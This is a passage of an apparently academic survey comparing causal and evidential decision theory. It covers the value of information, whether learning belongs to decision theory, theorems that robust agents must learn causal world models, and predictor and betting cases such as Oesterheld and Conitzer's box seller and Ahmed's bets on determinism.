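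John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he has already rigged. The first light might have been green, in which case his chance of torture is 0.5. His credence in torture given that he pays is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, and EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about the difference. CDT recommends keeping the dollar, since paying can't affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their calculation depends on a disputed question about how people should update their credences when they don't know what time it is.

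EDT may also let people excuse themselves from unwelcome tasks. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells asks whether a student who should study for a test but doesn't want to could do anything to make slacking off the right choice. Wells thinks this should be impossible, but argues that under EDT it is possible and sometimes advisable.

### Is CDT the only theory that values information?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024) as showing that no decision theory other than causal decision theory respects the value of information. This seems at first to conflict with Maher's example.

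Both can be correct if Nielsen's claim is about the theorem's usual setting, in which learning something is not itself a sign of anything the agent can't influence. Newcomb's problem shows how CDT and EDT differ there. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, so its credence in the million is 0.5. Now compare the value of its best act today with the value it expects its best act to have once it knows what is in the box, using the 0.5 as the probability of each discovery:

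| | Best act before learning | Expected value of best act after learning |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $501,000 | $501,000 |
| EDT | $950,000 | $501,000 |

After learning, both theories recommend taking both boxes, which pays $1,001,000 or $1,000. EDT's expected value falls by $449,000, although this calculation doesn't treat learning as bad news about the box. CDT avoids the drop because it uses the same probability, 0.5, before learning. In Finkelstein's experiment, looking changes the relevant credence from 0.5 to 0.9 before the volunteer has seen anything, so the experiment falls outside this setting.

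### When is an experiment worth its cost?

CDT recommends paying for an experiment if the value of the information is greater than the cost, since paying causes the agent to learn something that will improve its later choices. The smoker with a credence of 0.3 in the causal hypothesis should pay up to 0.7 for the results of a decisive trial.

A smoker who follows EDT and treats his smoking as evidence about his genes would pay nothing for the trial, because he would abstain whatever it showed. In this example, only CDT gives the agent a reason to investigate causes.

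If *q* is the smoker's credence in the causal hypothesis, a decisive trial is worth 1 − *q* when *q* is above 1/6, because he might learn that he can smoke without extra risk. Below 1/6, it is worth 5*q*, because he might learn that smoking is harmful and abstain. The value is greatest at 1/6, where he is indifferent between smoking and abstaining, and shrinks towards zero as he becomes certain of either hypothesis.

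The value of finding out also depends on how many choices the answer affects. A doctor might share the smoker's credence of 0.3 and advise many people who have the smoker's utilities. If running a trial reduces utility by 10, it is worth running for 15 such people, because the expected gain is 15 × 0.7 = 10.5, but not for 14.

Sometimes the only available experiment is to try the act. The patient from the earlier example doesn't know whether her body absorbs a drug. If *q* is now her credence that it does, taking the pill is worth 3 + 5*q* and going without is worth 4. Suppose her illness keeps coming back. Taking the pill gives her evidence, because her chance of recovery is 0.9 if her body absorbs the drug and 0.4 if it doesn't. She learns nothing by going without, because her chance of recovery is then 0.4 either way.

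Let *q* be 0.15. The pill is then worth 3.75, so trying it costs her 0.25 compared with going without. If she recovers, which has a probability of 0.475, *q* rises to about 0.28. The pill will be worth about 4.42 the next time she is ill, so she should take it again. If she doesn't recover, she should go back to doing without. Trying the pill therefore adds 0.475 × 0.42, or about 0.2, to the expected value of each later illness:

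| Later illnesses | Cost of trying the pill now | Expected later gain | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | Go without |
| One | 0.25 | 0.2 | Go without |
| Two | 0.25 | At least 0.4 | Take the pill |

The agent has to include these later gains when it evaluates the act, as in Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of CDT. A patient who considered only her present illness would go without every time, and *q* would stay at 0.15.

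Planning ahead won't always lead her to try the pill. Suppose *q* is 0.01, so trying it lowers her expected utility for that illness by 0.95. Even if one attempt were certain to settle the question, the answer would add only 0.04 to her expected utility for each later illness, because there is a 0.01 chance that she would gain 4 by switching to the pill. With 23 or fewer illnesses to come, she should never try it. If her body does absorb the drug, she will miss out on 4 units of expected utility every time she is ill, and she will never discover the mistake from what happens to her.

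A long life may not give her enough reason to try the pill if she cares less about the future. If each illness matters 90% as much to her as the one before, all her later illnesses together count for at most nine times as much as the present one. Finding out is then worth at most 36*q*, while trying the pill brings an expected loss of 1 − 5*q*. If *q* is below 1/41, or about 0.024, she will never try it, however many illnesses she has.

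EDT recommends the same choice, since her choice is no evidence about whether her body absorbs the drug. Both theories would also recommend a blood test if the loss from taking it were small enough. If the test were decisive and she had 20 illnesses to come that mattered equally to her, she should accept a loss of up to 0.8 to take it, but not the 0.95 she would lose by trying the pill.

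## Is learning part of a decision theory at all?

The patient with only 0.01 credence that her body absorbs the drug may never take the pill, and so may never find out that it would help her. An opponent of CDT could complain that following it keeps her ignorant. A common reply is that a decision theory picks an act given a world model (the agent's beliefs about the world), and how the agent arrived at those beliefs is a separate subject. On this view, which we can call the *separation thesis*, it is never a good objection to a decision theory that an agent who follows it can never learn X.

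### The case for the separation thesis

The best argument for the thesis is that the same rule can be combined with any way of forming beliefs. Imagine three agents who follow CDT. One conditionalises from sensible priors. Another is the castaway who thinks that a hundred green birds are a sign that a pink one is coming. The third rolls dice every morning to choose its credences. They all rank their options with the same formula, but they learn very different amounts. An agent could also switch from CDT to EDT and still draw the same conclusions from any clinical trial.

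Bad priors also harm agents whatever decision rule they follow. A smoker who has ruled out that smoking causes cancer would gain nothing by switching to EDT or deciding by coin toss.

We can check whether a decision rule causes a failure to learn by removing the decision. Suppose an observer has the smoker's priors and reads the same survey, but never has to decide whether to smoke. Her credence that smoking causes cancer stays at 0.1, as his did. Because she isn't making a decision, her decision rule can't be stopping her from learning.

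### What a fuller theory would include

Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks a comprehensive version of CDT would cover how people infer causes from evidence as well as how to calculate expected utility. CDT relies on inductive logic for an account of that inference, and on metaphysics for an account of causation. Weirich cites methods for inferring causal graphs from statistics, and Timothy Williamson's account of how people learn counterfactuals. According to Williamson, someone learns that B would happen if A did by imagining A and reliably arriving at B, with experience constraining what they imagine.

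This challenges the separation thesis less than it may seem to, because a comprehensive theory would still have two parts, and an agent could replace one while keeping the other. The disagreement is partly about whether to call both parts "decision theory".

People who design learning agents complain, more practically, that a theory leaves out much of their problem if it applies only once the agent's model is ready. Philosophers usually supply the model along with the problem, for example by stating that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, or that the predictor is right 95% of the time. A designer can't do this for every situation an agent will meet, so the agent has to build its model while it acts.

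*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) combines the two tasks. Its agent is unsure of the current state of the world and of how an intervention may have changed the way the world works. It keeps one set of credences over both and plans with them. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of steps, the value of the best plan is a piecewise linear and convex function of these credences, which means that its graph consists of straight pieces and never bends downwards.

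The smoker's problem has a graph of this kind. If *q* is his credence that smoking causes cancer, his best option is worth −4 − 3*q* when *q* is below 1/6 and −5 + 3*q* when it is above, so the graph is V-shaped. At *q* = 0.3 its height is −4.1, which is the value of acting now. A straight line between the two ends of the V has a height of −3.4 at that point, which is the value he expects from learning the answer in a decisive trial before he acts. The trial is therefore worth the difference, 0.7.

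### Which concept of cause?

The content of the agent's beliefs makes the separation thesis harder to defend. CDT requires the agent to distinguish what its acts influence from what they don't, and people who agree about all the data can disagree about what "influence" means.

Suppose an agent has watched thousands of people face Newcomb's predictor. The agent knows how often each choice went with each forecast, and that the forecast always came first. Most causal decision theorists would conclude that the choice has no influence on the forecast. But in 2012 Wolfgang Spohn proposed a causal model that distinguishes a decision from its execution, and argued that CDT recommends taking one box under this model. More observation wouldn't settle the matter, because Spohn and his opponents could agree on every frequency.

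If an agent has even a small credence that its choice influences the forecast, CDT's advice would change. Let *r* be that credence, and suppose the influence would make the forecast correct 95% of the time. If there is influence, taking one box is better by $899,000. If there isn't, taking both is better by $1,000. The agent should therefore take one box if 899,000*r* is greater than 1,000(1 − *r*), that is, when *r* is above 1/900.

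If an agent's concept of causation rules out influence on earlier events, and the agent is certain that the forecast came first, then *r* is zero. No record of correct forecasts will change this, because of what the agent means by "influence", a notion CDT uses in its formula. If a version of CDT defines influence, it also limits which world models an agent can use with it.

Some philosophers think decision theory could help explain causation. Hitchcock argued in 1996 that agents should pretend that nothing causally influences their acts. The states they use in decisions would then match those that some theories use to define causal relevance. If so, the concept of cause in the agent's model comes partly from the standpoint of a decision-maker.

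### Credences about one's own acts

Philosophers also disagree about what an agent may believe about the choice it is making. Isaac Levi argued in 2000 that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that while people are deciding what to do, they have no degrees of belief about what they will do. He rejected both Jeffrey's EDT and Joyce's CDT because they allow an agent to have such degrees of belief.

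One reason for doubt is that the usual way of measuring credences doesn't work for an agent's credences about her own acts. If someone is willing to take either side of a bet at even odds, we normally infer that their credence is 1/2. But suppose the student who is deciding whether to study is offered a bet on which she gains 1 unit of utility if she doesn't study and loses 1 if she does. Without the bet, studying was worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she was going to study. With it, studying is worth −0.9 and not studying 0.4, so she should take the bet and skip studying. Her willingness to bet reflects her control over the outcome, so we can't infer from it what she previously expected to do.

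Joyce replied in 2002 that CDT doesn't need credences about acts. EDT uses the credence in a state given an act, which by the usual definition involves dividing by the credence in the act. CDT instead uses the agent's credence in what would happen if it performed the act, which doesn't require a credence in the act itself. Joyce also thought that deliberating agents may have credences about their own acts. He took the betting example to show only that bets measure these credences poorly, because a bet can change the credence it is meant to measure, just as a thermometer can change the temperature of a liquid.

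Joyce's first reply is enough for Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do. It is less helpful for the two bets about determinism discussed earlier. On one account of counterfactuals, the agent should take bet A only if its credence that it will take A is above 9/11. If Levi is right, the agent has no such credence while it is deciding, so CDT gives no answer.

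In 2007 Joyce added that people who see themselves as free don't have to base their predictions of their own choices on their past behaviour. Suppose the student didn't study for her last nine exams. An observer would expect her not to study for this one either. But according to Joyce, if she is now deciding to study, her decision is new evidence that she will, and she can believe that she will despite her record.

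Levi forbids people from having credences about a choice while they are making it, whereas Joyce lets the decision itself support those credences. Neither rule applies to an observer, so what an agent should believe about its choice depends partly on the fact that it is deciding. This makes little difference to most learning about causes. The patient's credence that her body absorbs the drug, for example, doesn't depend on whether she expects to take the pill.

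### Acts that determine what evidence arrives

An agent's decisions also affect what it can learn. Suppose two patients who will each fall ill many times have credence 0.15 that their bodies absorb the drug, and both conditionalise on what they see. One plans for later illnesses and takes the pill, and if she recovers three times in a row, her credence rises to 0.67. The other considers only her present illness, so she never takes the pill and her credence stays at 0.15.

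These patients have the same priors and learn the same way, but end up with different beliefs because they choose differently. The test of removing the stakes would not reveal this, since an observer who makes no choices has to rely on evidence that somebody else gathered.

The choice between CDT and EDT can have a similar effect. The smoker who followed CDT had a reason to pay for a decisive trial and the one who followed EDT didn't, so only the first would find out whether smoking causes cancer. A decision rule helps determine which evidence the agent gets, although it doesn't determine what that evidence supports.

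### Three meanings of "can never learn"

The objection that an agent "can never learn X" could mean any of the following:

| Meaning | Example | Could a different decision rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prior rules X out | The smoker gives no credence to smoking causing cancer | No |
| The agent never has a reason to gather evidence for X | The patient thinks the pill is very unlikely to work | Sometimes |
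| The agent learns X, but its rule makes no use of it | A two-boxer knows that the predictor is reliable | Yes |

If the agent's prior rules X out, the prior is at fault, unless a version of the theory requires that prior, for example by assuming that no choice can influence an earlier forecast. In that case, a critic could object to that version's account of causation.

An agent may be acting sensibly even if it never has a reason to look for evidence. The patient with a credence of 0.01 and 20 more illnesses to come expects to lose more by trying the pill than she would gain by finding out. EDT also advises her not to try it. Someone who knows that her body absorbs the drug can see that she is missing out, but no decision rule can use information she doesn't have. To turn this into an objection, a critic needs a case in which the rule rejects evidence that the agent should want, given its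 own beliefs and goals.

Professor Finkelstein's experiment is the closest we have come to such a case, since under CDT the volunteer should not look in a box even though looking is free. But the volunteer can reply that looking would lead her to accept a bet she now considers bad. Whether this reason is good enough is a fair question about CDT.

Not using what one has learned is a different problem from not learning it. Someone who has just taken both of Newcomb's boxes would bet that the opaque box is empty, so they have learned that choices and predictions go together. CDT gives this correlation no weight when it ranks the options. If that is a mistake, it is a flaw in CDT rather than a failure to learn. An agent that keeps losing to a predictor may know very well how accurate the predictor is, though critics often accuse such an agent of failing to learn.

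### Does success require a causal model?

Under the separation thesis, an agent can combine a good decision rule with a terrible model. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

They measure how well an agent does by its *regret*, the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's own. A policy specifies what the agent does given what it observes. The changes are interventions on variables in the environment, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't practise under the new conditions.

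The smoking example illustrates the proof. A forecaster guesses whether a randomly chosen person will get cancer, and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if wrong. Suppose smoking causes cancer. If a researcher makes the person smoke, the chance of cancer is 0.8, so the forecaster should guess "cancer". If the researcher instead prevents cancer directly, the forecaster should guess "no cancer".

Suppose the researcher makes the person smoke with probability *m* and otherwise prevents cancer. The guess "cancer" is right with probability 0.8*m*, and "no cancer" with probability 1 − 0.8*m*. These are equal when *m* is 0.625, so a perfect forecaster changes her guess at that point. Someone who saw her switch at *m* could calculate the chance of cancer when people are forced to smoke as 1/(2*m*), which is 0.8.

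If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the chance of cancer under forced smoking is only 0.5, so the perfect forecaster never prefers "cancer" while *m* is below 1. We can repeat the test with forced abstaining, where the chance of cancer is 0.2 if smoking causes cancer and 0.5 if the gene causes both. We can therefore tell from her guesses whether smoking causes cancer. Richens and Everitt's proof applies this method to every variable that influences the agent's utility, including variables it can't observe.

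If the forecaster isn't perfect, her guesses reveal less. With a regret of up to 0.1, she could switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the inferred chance of cancer could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt show that when the regret is small, such errors grow in proportion to it. Some weak causal relations may also go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find policies with low regret.

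The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's choice doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects its utility. The forecaster meets this condition because her guess can't give anyone cancer.
- No single policy is best under all conditions. If "no cancer" were always the best guess, she could succeed without knowing anything about causes.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the agent's utility function and which variables to consider, and these variables include all common causes.
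- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects how spread out the outcomes are but not their average.

The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could acquire the model. A forecaster who has read only the survey of people who chose for themselves whether to smoke can't tell the two hypotheses apart. If *m* is 0.8, her regret is 0.2 if she guesses "cancer" and the gene is the cause, and 0.28 if she guesses "no cancer" and smoking is the cause. She can't be sure of doing well until she has evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. Richens and Everitt likewise say that training an AI system can't produce a robust agent if the training data leave the causal model undetermined.

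The theorem does not favour CDT over EDT either. The forecaster's guess gives her no new evidence about who will get cancer, so both theories recommend the same guess. The theorem also does not cover predictors that respond to an agent's policy, because it assumes that the agent can change its policy without changing the rest of the environment.

### Agents that influence their environment

Recent papers extend the result to agents that can affect their surroundings, as most agents can. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their acts change the environment. "Mediation" means that an act affects utility through something else in the environment.

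One example in their work is an AI system that controls a lawn sprinkler. It gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using the sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet.

An earlier version of the work, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how much a proof may have to assume. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an algorithm that extracts a causal model from an agent's policies, but its user must already know what the agent's choice directly influences, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the user would have to know how the sprinkler and rain affect the grass, and could then work out how likely rain is in each month. The algorithm therefore doesn't discover the effects of the agent's own acts, which matter most to CDT.

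In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do recover the effects of acts. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, including goals that involve a sequence of steps. The agent can see the full state of the environment, every state can be reached from every other, and the chances that an act will lead from one state to another never change.

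The patient's pill illustrates their method. Suppose an agent will take the pill in each of ten illnesses, and must first choose whether its goal is to recover at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the chance of recovery is 0.9, the best agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 8, and "at most *k*" from 9 onwards. If the chance is 0.4, it switches at *k* = 4. We can therefore estimate the chance of recovery from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

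The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. Let P be the true chance that an act leads to a particular state, *n* the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is one half and the agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent would have to handle goals of 101 steps for the same guarantee to hold.

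Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still recovered the chances with a low average error. This error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

By contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next act needs no such model. Similarly, if the patient considers only her present illness, her choice shows whether she thinks taking the pill is better than going without it, but not how likely she thinks it is to work.

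Learning to pursue new goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose an agent knows how each treatment changes the chances of having a fever, a headache, both or neither. It can then pursue any goal involving these symptoms, even if it doesn't know whether the fever causes the headache. But it would need to know that to predict what happens to the headache when somebody lowers the fever in a new way.

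Three papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. One of them, Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although its acts give a less accurate picture of what it has learned.

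*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires agents to do well only on average, instead of on every goal. It recovers what would happen under each act, but not answers to questions such as whether a patient who took a pill and got better would have got better without it. Lewis's version of CDT doesn't need those answers, because an agent can choose using only the chances of each outcome under each act.

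In the earlier theorems, the agent receives a description of its task or environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption. Its agent sees only its own history of acts and observations, so whatever it knows about its environment must be in its memory. This is closer to learning from experience.

### Can we tell the rule and the model apart?

These theorems concern agents that succeed, whatever rule they follow. They don't imply that following CDT leads to a good causal model. An agent that follows CDT but is certain of a false causal graph may do badly in many environments, in which case the theorems don't apply to it. This fits the separation thesis, since a good rule doesn't guarantee a good model. But a designer who wants an agent to succeed in many environments has to make sure it can acquire a good causal model.

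The theorems also don't show that an agent stores its model in a separate part. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) asks how different ways of training an agent affect the causal knowledge it acquires.

To infer a model from behaviour, we also have to assume something about how the agent makes decisions. The proofs assume that it comes close to the best possible results for a known utility function or set of goals. Without this assumption, different combinations of decision rule and model can produce the same behaviour. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may follow EDT and believe that the choice has no influence on the forecast. Or they may follow CDT and have a credence of 0.01 that the choice does influence it,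 which is well above the 1/900 needed for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

We would have to watch these two people in another problem to tell them apart. Suppose both are certain that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, that smoking itself is harmless, and that their own choice is a sign of whether they have the gene. With the utilities from the earlier example, the one who follows EDT will abstain and the one who follows CDT will smoke.

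## Does an agent that keeps losing to a predictor show a failure to learn?

Critics who say that an agent following CDT "can never learn" something often have a guessing game in mind. In each round, the player can say "zero", say "one" or leave. A predictor who knows the player well guesses which number the player will say. If the guess is wrong, the player gains 3 units of utility and the game ends. If the guess is right, the player loses 1 unit and faces the same choice again. A player who leaves neither gains nor loses anything in that round, and the game ends.

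Let *p* be the player's credence that the guess is "zero". The options are then worth:

- Say "one": 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1
- Say "zero": 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*
- Leave: 0

CDT uses the same *p* for both answers, because the player can't influence the guess. The values of the two answers therefore always add up to 2, so at least one is worth 1 or more, and CDT recommends playing whatever *p* is.

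Now suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The average result of a round is 0.01 × 3 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.96, so the player would do better to leave. But after each loss the player faces the same choice, and CDT again recommends playing. The critics conclude that the player can never learn how good the predictor is.

### What the player knows

The player can learn this easily. Suppose it starts with equal credence in two hypotheses, that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the predictor guesses by tossing a coin. Each loss multiplies the odds of the 99% hypothesis by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. After ten losses in a row, the player's credence in it is 0.999. If the player has said its next number but not yet heard the guess, it would risk $90 to win $1 on a bet that it has lost again.

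The trouble is that this knowledge never makes leaving look best. It can affect *p*, but in an unhelpful way. Suppose the player is 90% confident that it will say "zero" if it plays:

| Predictor's accuracy | Credence that the guess is "zero" | Value of saying "one" under CDT | Real average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.892 | 2.57 | −0.96 |

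The more accurate the player thinks the predictor is, the more confident it becomes that the guess is "zero", and the better "one" looks, even as the real average falls. If the player instead thinks its own answer is equally likely to be either number, *p* is 0.5 whatever the accuracy, and both answers are worth 1.

EDT recommends leaving. A player who follows it is 99% confident that the guess will match whichever number they say, so either answer has an expected value of −0.96. A follower of CDT can know just as much about the predictor. In the terms of the last section, the follower of CDT has learned that the guess will probably match, but their decision rule doesn't use that fact.

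### Is the world model to blame?

Some defenders of CDT appeal to the separation thesis and blame the player's world model rather than CDT. A sensible player, they say, would notice that whenever it leans towards "one", the predictor has probably foreseen it. It would then lean towards "zero", notice the same thing, and lean back. Since it could never settle on a forecast of the guess, it would give up and leave.

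They support this by removing the stakes, as in the test from the last section. If the predictor can foresee people's answers, anyone asked to name the number it will *not* guess will nearly always fail, whatever decision theory they follow.

This test shows that nobody can outguess the predictor, but the player already believes that. The player also has a credence on which it can settle. If it is equally confident that it will say "zero" or "one", it should be equally confident in the two guesses, and noticing how good the predictor is gives it no reason to change either credence. At that point each answer is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, so CDT still recommends playing. (Some causal decision theorists do think that an agent must reflect until its credences settle before it acts, but here reflection doesn't lead to the exit.)

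Critics do better to answer that the player's model is accurate but CDT ignores part of it. The player correctly believes that its answer doesn't influence the guess and that the two nearly always match. CDT uses only the first belief to compare the options.

A player who wrongly thought its answer probably influenced the guess would leave and save its money. Suppose the player has credence *r* that its answer influences the guess, making the guess match its answer 99% of the time, and otherwise finds the two possible guesses equally likely. Each answer is then worth −0.96*r* + (1 − *r*), which is negative when *r* is above about 0.51. One proposed repair to CDT allows an agent to believe that it has such an influence when that belief fits its experience.

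So the game doesn't show a failure to learn, but it may still show a flaw in CDT. A causal decision theorist can reply that after every loss, the player would have gained 3 by saying the other number. That is true, but it is a weaker reason to play than the similar argument is for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent already knows that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both. In this game, a friend who could see the guess would recommend "one" in some rounds and "zero" in others, and the player doesn't know which. Neither answer is better than leaving under both guesses. CDT recommends playing only because it averages over the two guesses with a single set of credences.

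### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) bases its argument on almost the same game, played with money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be correct.

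A box that the buyer takes contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. But the seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's credences that each box contains money must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer should buy it. Once he has paid, he will treat his purchase as evidence and think that the box is probably empty.

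The case is a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers usually leave with less money than one-boxers, but they can say that the predictor never gave them a chance at the million. The buyer, by contrast, could have kept all his money by declining the offer. Someone who can predict him also has a reason to make the offer, so the situation could arise in practice.

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which counts against the defence that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the box instead of $3. CDT then values at least one box at $0.125 or more above its price, but the buyer loses $0.10 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had won 61%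 more often than it had lost. If the buyer is a computer program that doesn't use randomness, a seller with a copy of its code can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could escape by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then find the $3 half the time and make a profit on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to do this, because the value of choosing at random is an average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the higher one. At most he is indifferent, and he might break ties alphabetically. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause him to lose, so under CDT he would have a reason not to.

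Another defence is that decision theories aren't meant for such cases, just as nobody judges a car by how well it drives underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer think few decision theorists will find this attractive. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists use to argue for their theory.

An extended version of the case adds a choice on Monday, before the offer on Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. He can't commit himself in advance to refusing the boxes, so he expects to buy one and to lose $0.25 on average. CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20, a certain loss that he could have avoided by turning down both offers.

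The buyer's knowledge of the seller's accuracy now affects his decision. On Monday, he forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event, and he expects it to turn out badly. On Tuesday, the purchase is the act he is evaluating, so CDT has him ignore what it indicates about the boxes. An agent that didn't know how accurate the seller was would have no reason to pay on Monday.

Changing one's mind over time isn't always a fault. In the contract example from Everitt and colleagues, CDT recommends paying for a commitment to one-boxing only before the predictor makes its forecast, because the agent can't influence the forecast after that. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday.

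### Would the player really play forever?

A player can lose literally forever only if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a player who refuses to leave first wins in round 100 on average, after 99 losses, for a total of −96.

The result also depends on what the predictor bases its guess on. Suppose the player writes down its answer on Monday, and the predictor guesses on Tuesday from something the answer has affected, such as the player's mood. Because the answer influences the guess, CDT gives each answer a value of −0.96, and the player leaves. Critics exclude this case by stipulating that the answer has no influence on the guess, even if the guess comes later.

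A more interesting possibility is that the player looks ahead, as the buyer does on Monday. What follows is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose the player knows that the predictor is 99% accurate and always finds the two guesses equally likely. It treats its later choices as events to forecast, so it expects to lose 0.96 in a later round that it plays. Let W be the total it expects from later rounds if it loses this one. Playing now is worth

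0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 + W) = 1 + W/2

| Later rounds it expects to play until it wins | W | Value of playing now | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | Play |
| At most one | −0.96 | 0.52 | Play |
| At most two | −1.91 | 0.04 | Play |
| At most three | −2.85 | −0.43 | Leave |
| No limit | −96 | −47 | Leave |

Leaving now prevents the later losses, and CDT counts this causal benefit. If winning didn't end the game, two later rounds would be enough to make the player leave, because playing would be worth 1 − 2 × 0.96 = −0.92.

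A player that expects to go on playing until it wins therefore has a strong reason to stop immediately. It would continue only if it was at least 97% confident that it knew the current guess. But if it expects to leave next time, it faces no later losses, and playing once more is worth 1. In a game with a fixed maximum number of rounds, the player can work backwards from the last one. It should leave whenever the number of rounds remaining, including the current one, is a multiple of four. It would leave a 100-round game immediately and a 103-round game after at most three rounds.

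But not every way of planning ahead produces this result. In the sequential version of CDT that Everitt and colleagues proposed, the agent evaluates its later acts as interventions too. The player would then value each later round at 1, like the present one. It would expect a total of 2 from a game without a limit, and would play until it won. The buyer who planned this way would value Tuesday's offer at $0.50 or more, so he would refuse to pay on Monday and then buy a box, which avoids the certain loss but still loses money on average.

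So an agent that follows CDT may play forever if it considers one round at a time or treats its future choices as interventions. If it instead forecasts those choices as an observer would, it can use what it has learned about the predictor to decide to leave.

### A bet on the distant past

The player in the guessing game is unsure what the guess is, but Arif Ahmed devised a case in which the agent knows exactly how each option will turn out. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past and the laws of nature together determine that she will now take Bet 2. The payoffs are the same as in Hedden's bets, described earlier. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

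Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows she will win $1 if she takes Bet 2 and lose $1 if she takes Bet 1. But Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it if P and its negation can serve as states. Gallow denied that they can serve as states under Lewis's theory.

Suzie has nothing left to learn about how her choice is connected to P. She could play a thousand times, with a new proposition about each choice, and lose $1 every time. The losses would only confirm what she already believed, and on Ahmed's reading CDT would still recommend Bet 1. The case is therefore poor evidence that followers of CDT can't learn, but a serious challenge to CDT's advice.

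Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. They included causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Newcomb's problem divides people much more evenly. It also requires the agent to believe in an extraordinary predictor, while Suzie only has to believe in determinism, as many ordinary people do.

Ahmed considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that an act causes whatever an agent could control by performing it. Suzie's choice would then influence the distant past, and CDT would recommend Bet 2. But if determinism is true, every human act would influence the distant past in the same way, and Ahmed doubts that a theory that implies this is still about causation.

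Another reply is that CDT applies only to free choices, and that a choice isn't free if the past determines it. Ahmed answers with a case that doesn't need determinism. In it, the laws of nature make a proposition Q about the past 80% likely to be false if Suzie takes Bet 1, and 80% likely to be true if she takes Bet 2.

| | Q is true | Q is false | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $3 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
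| Bet 2 | $1 | −$3 | $0.20 |

Bet 1 pays $2 more in both columns, so CDT recommends it, although Suzie should expect to lose money by taking it. To exclude this case as well, a causal decision theorist would have to say that CDT doesn't apply to people whose choices are connected to the past in this way. Ahmed replies that people need advice about the decisions they face, whether or not those decisions count as free.

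### How causal decision theorists respond

James Joyce defended CDT's advice in 2016. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes his argument for a version in which the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. If it is true, only one of the bets is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, so Joyce thinks the agent isn't really choosing. He concludes that she should evaluate her options assuming determinism is false. The past then leaves both bets open, and Bet 1 is better.

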